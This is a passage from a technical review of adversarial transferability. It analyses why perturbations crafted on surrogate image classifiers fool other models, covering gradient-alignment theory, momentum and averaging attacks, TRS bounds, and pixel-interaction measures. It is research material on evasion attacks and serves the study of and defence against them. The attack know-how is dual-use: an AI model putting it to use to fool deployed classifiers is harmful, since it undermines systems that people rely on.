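J_victim(x + δ) ≈ J_victim(x) + δ · v, with v = ∇J_victim(x).

The inner product δ · v multiplies each pixel's change by the victim's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The loss therefore rises most when the changes follow the victim's gradient, which the attacker can't see.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient g instead. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε, the best choice for the surrogate is δ = ε · g/‖g‖. The victim's loss then rises by

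ε · (g · v)/‖g‖ = ε · ‖v‖ · cos(g, v).

An attacker with full access to the victim would achieve a rise of ε · ‖v‖, so the cosine is the share of a direct attack's effect that transfers. With the ε-box and a sign step, the rise is ε times the difference between the sum of |vᵢ| over pixels where the two gradients agree in sign and the sum over pixels where they disagree.

A two-pixel example shows how momentum can improve the alignment. Suppose the victim's gradient is (0.02, 0.01) throughout, the step size is 1.6 and μ = 1.

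| Step | Surrogate's normalized gradient | I-FGSM moves | Accumulator | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.1) | up, down | (0.9, −0.1) | up, down |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | up, up | (1.4, 0.4) | up, up |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.1) | up, down | (2.3, 0.3) | up, up |

I-FGSM changes the image by (4.8, −1.6) and MI-FGSM by (4.8, 1.6), which are equally large perturbations. The victim's loss rises by 0.096 − 0.016 = 0.080 with I-FGSM and by 0.096 + 0.016 = 0.112 with MI-FGSM. Momentum raises the loss more because the surrogate's gradients for the second pixel are positive on average, like the victim's, although two of the three are negative. If the victim's gradient were (0.02, −0.01), I-FGSM would raise the loss more, by the same margin. A steadier direction therefore helps only when the victim's gradient shares the steady part of the surrogate's gradients.

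The same reasoning applies to averaging. Suppose K surrogate gradients have equal length, any two of them have cosine c, and each has cosine r with the victim's gradient. Their mean then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

r · √(K / (1 + (K − 1) · c)).

At c = 1, all the gradients are the same and averaging gains nothing, as in variance tuning with a radius of zero. At c = 0.05, averaging multiplies the alignment by 2.6 for 10 gradients, 3.2 for 20 and 3.7 for 40, and by at most 4.5 however many are averaged. Success levels off in the same way as the number of samples grows. This limit would also explain why adding transformations to an attack that already samples widely gains so little. But the formula assumes that every sampled gradient is equally well aligned with the victim's, which becomes less plausible as the samples move further from the image.

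Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten 8s and 9s. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks, each in a more and a less strongly regularized version. Regularization discourages complicated functions during training. The better the surrogate's gradient aligned with the victim's, the more the perturbation resembled one made directly on the victim, and the more of a direct attack's effect it kept. Perturbations made on strongly regularized surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app, confirmed the main findings.

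These experiments are better evidence about which surrogate to choose than about which update to use, because the team varied the models but kept the same attack algorithm. They also measured the cosine on unaltered images, where it depends only on the two models, so it is the same for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The models were far smaller than ImageNet networks.

For perturbations of any size, the linear approximation has an exact counterpart:

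J_victim(x + δ) − J_victim(x) = δ · (mean of ∇J_victim along the straight line from x to x + δ).

In this form, the alignment account is true by definition and explains almost nothing, because any perturbation that raises the victim's loss must be aligned with this mean gradient. A measure by Liang and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues describe in their survey, has the same limitation. It divides the change that a transferred perturbation causes in the victim's output by the change from a perturbation made on the victim itself, so it measures how well an attack transferred but doesn't explain why.

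Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the surrogate is trained on different samples of data. Surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse. This variability gives the overfitting explanation a measurable quantity, since a loss peak that moves when the training sample changes is peculiar to one model. Neighbourhood averaging may help for a related reason, because smoothing the surrogate's loss could have a similar effect to choosing a simpler surrogate.

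### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) uses gradient alignment to bound the probability that a targeted example fools both of two models. It assumes that both losses are β-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. The lower bound has the form C − k · √(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients for any image and label. The upper bound is

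(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model gives the target label on any such image. B is the largest gradient length, S′ is the largest cosine, and ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, no perturbation can align fully with both. The best compromise is 45 degrees from each, so the square root is 0.71 instead of 1. With ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ_min = 5, εB = 2 and β = 0, the bound is 20% when the gradients point the same way and about 13% when they are at right angles.

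Smoothness matters because two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere even when their decision boundaries nearly coincide, if one boundary zigzags finely around the other. *TRS* tests this by training ensembles whose members should not share weaknesses. Under a 50-step PGD attack on handwritten digits, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy, while one also trained for smoothness had 93.0%. The attack had full access to the ensemble, and smoother models are harder to fool directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness on transfer.

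The bounds can't explain differences between updates either. The lower bound depends on the attack mainly through its success on the surrogate, so I-FGSM should transfer better than FGSM and match MI-FGSM. Measured transfer contradicts both predictions. S is also a worst case over all images, so a single image on which the gradients oppose each other weakens the guarantee for every other image.

As printed, the lower bound guarantees nothing even when the surrogate and the victim are the same network. In that case, one of the subtracted terms is at least as large as the attack's success rate (provided that term's denominator is positive), so the bound is at most zero. The upper bound applies only when the perturbation is small enough to keep that bound's denominator positive.

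### How much do the altered pixels depend on one another?

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, argue that perturbations transfer better when their pixels interact less. They treat the altered pixels as players in a cooperative game. The score v(S) is the lead of the strongest wrong label over the true label on the surrogate when the attacker alters only the pixels in the set S. A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution to this lead over every order in which the attacker could alter the pixels. The interaction between two pixels is the amount by which altering one raises the Shapley value of the other.

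Suppose a perturbation has two pixels, and the wrong label's lead is −4 on the original image, −3 with only the first pixel altered, −2 with only the second and +1 with both. Separately, the pixels add 1 and 2. Together they add 5, so their interaction is 2. Averaged over all pairs of n pixels, the interaction is

(1/(n − 1)) · mean over i of [v(all) − v(all but i) − v(only i) + v(none)].

The formula compares what each pixel adds to an otherwise finished perturbation with what it adds to the original image. When the individual changes are small, the average interaction is roughly proportional to how much the surrogate's slope along the perturbation increases between the original image and the finished example. A perturbation with little interaction gets most of its effect from the slope at the original image, while one with a lot of interaction relies on curvature. If curvature differs more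 between models than slope does, perturbations with low interaction should transfer better. Interaction is therefore closely related to gradient alignment and flatness.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues made perturbations on two ResNets and transferred them to two DenseNets, and vice versa. They varied how strongly the attack penalizes large perturbations, but stopped every run when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. They measured the interaction between the cells of a 16-by-16 grid because measuring it between pixels would take too long. The penalty strengths that produced less interaction tended to increase the wrong label's lead over the correct one on the victim model more. But each data point is an average over all the test images at one penalty strength, so anything else that changes with the penalty could cause the correlation.

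The same paper argues that several existing attacks transfer better because they lower the interaction. One is the variance-reduced attack (VR), which averages gradients over random Gaussian noise, a form of neighbourhood averaging. Another is the skip gradient method (SGM), which makes more use of the gradient through a network's skip connections. The table gives the average interaction.

| Surrogate | PGD | VR | SGM |
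|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | 0.097 | −0.012 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.270 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.395 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.137 | 0.308 |

SGM and VR both have less interaction than PGD and transfer better. Comparing them with each other is a harder test, because SGM has less interaction on the ResNets and VR has less on the DenseNets. According to the paper's success rates, the attack with less interaction transferred better in 18 of 26 pairings of surrogate and victim. ResNet-152 is the exception among the surrogates, because SGM has much less interaction there but did worse than VR on four of six victims.

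For momentum, the paper gives a proof but no measurement. The proof replaces MI-FGSM with a simpler attack that adds the plain mean of all gradients so far at each step, without taking its sign. Over ten steps, the first gradient counts 29 times as much as the last, so the attack resembles a single-step one. Under the proof's approximation, the iterative attack has more interaction than the single-step attack, and this kind of momentum removes half of the difference.

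If that carries over to sign steps, MI-FGSM should transfer better than I-FGSM but worse than FGSM. In tests by Dong and colleagues, however, MI-FGSM beat both in all 24 pairings. Perturbation size doesn't explain why it beat FGSM, because FGSM's perturbation is the largest of the three.

Wang and colleagues also built an attack that subtracts the average interaction, multiplied by a weight λ, from the loss. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, this penalty raised success on Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%, and in a separate test success increased with λ. They count this as further proof of the correlation, but the penalty does more than reduce the interaction. Its gradient combines gradients at images missing one cell of the perturbation with gradients at images where only one cell is perturbed, so the attack also uses information from other points.

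Plain averaging (VR) does about as well as the interaction penalty. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the penalty reached success rates of 56.4% on Inception-v3 and 54.2% on Inception-v4, compared with 56.8% and 58.3% for VR. Perturbations that only minimized the interaction, with no term for misclassification, still transferred moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that these perturbations damage patterns the network relies on.

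*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives another proof of the negative correlation between interaction and transferability. It links less interaction to more balanced predictions, and more balanced predictions to better transfer. The proof depends on two assumptions about transferability.

### When victims rank the attacks differently

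No single number measured on the surrogate can explain why the ranking of attacks changes with the victim. The interaction, flatness and the surrogate's loss are all computed on the surrogate alone, so each gives the same ranking for every victim. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, RAP beats VMI-FGSM on convolutional networks but loses to it by 21 points on the denoising defence HGD. Likewise, large early steps made MI-FGSM transfer better to ordinary networks and worse to adversarially trained ones.

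The overfitting account can explain these reversals if an attack can overfit to a whole family of models. The large early steps might exploit weaknesses that ordinary ImageNet networks share and adversarially trained ones lack. This is plausible, but it makes the account much harder to test, because one can define the family after seeing the results. The gradient alignment account needs no extra assumption to allow for reversals, since each victim model has its own gradient. For the same reason, it is compatible with any ranking unless someone measures the victim's gradients.

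Such measurements could help explain why the gradient-guided samples of Niu and colleagues work better than random ones. The guided samples may be better aligned with the victim (a higher r in the averaging formula) or differ more from one another (a lower c). A researcher can't tell which is true from success rates, but with access to both models could compute r and c directly at every step.
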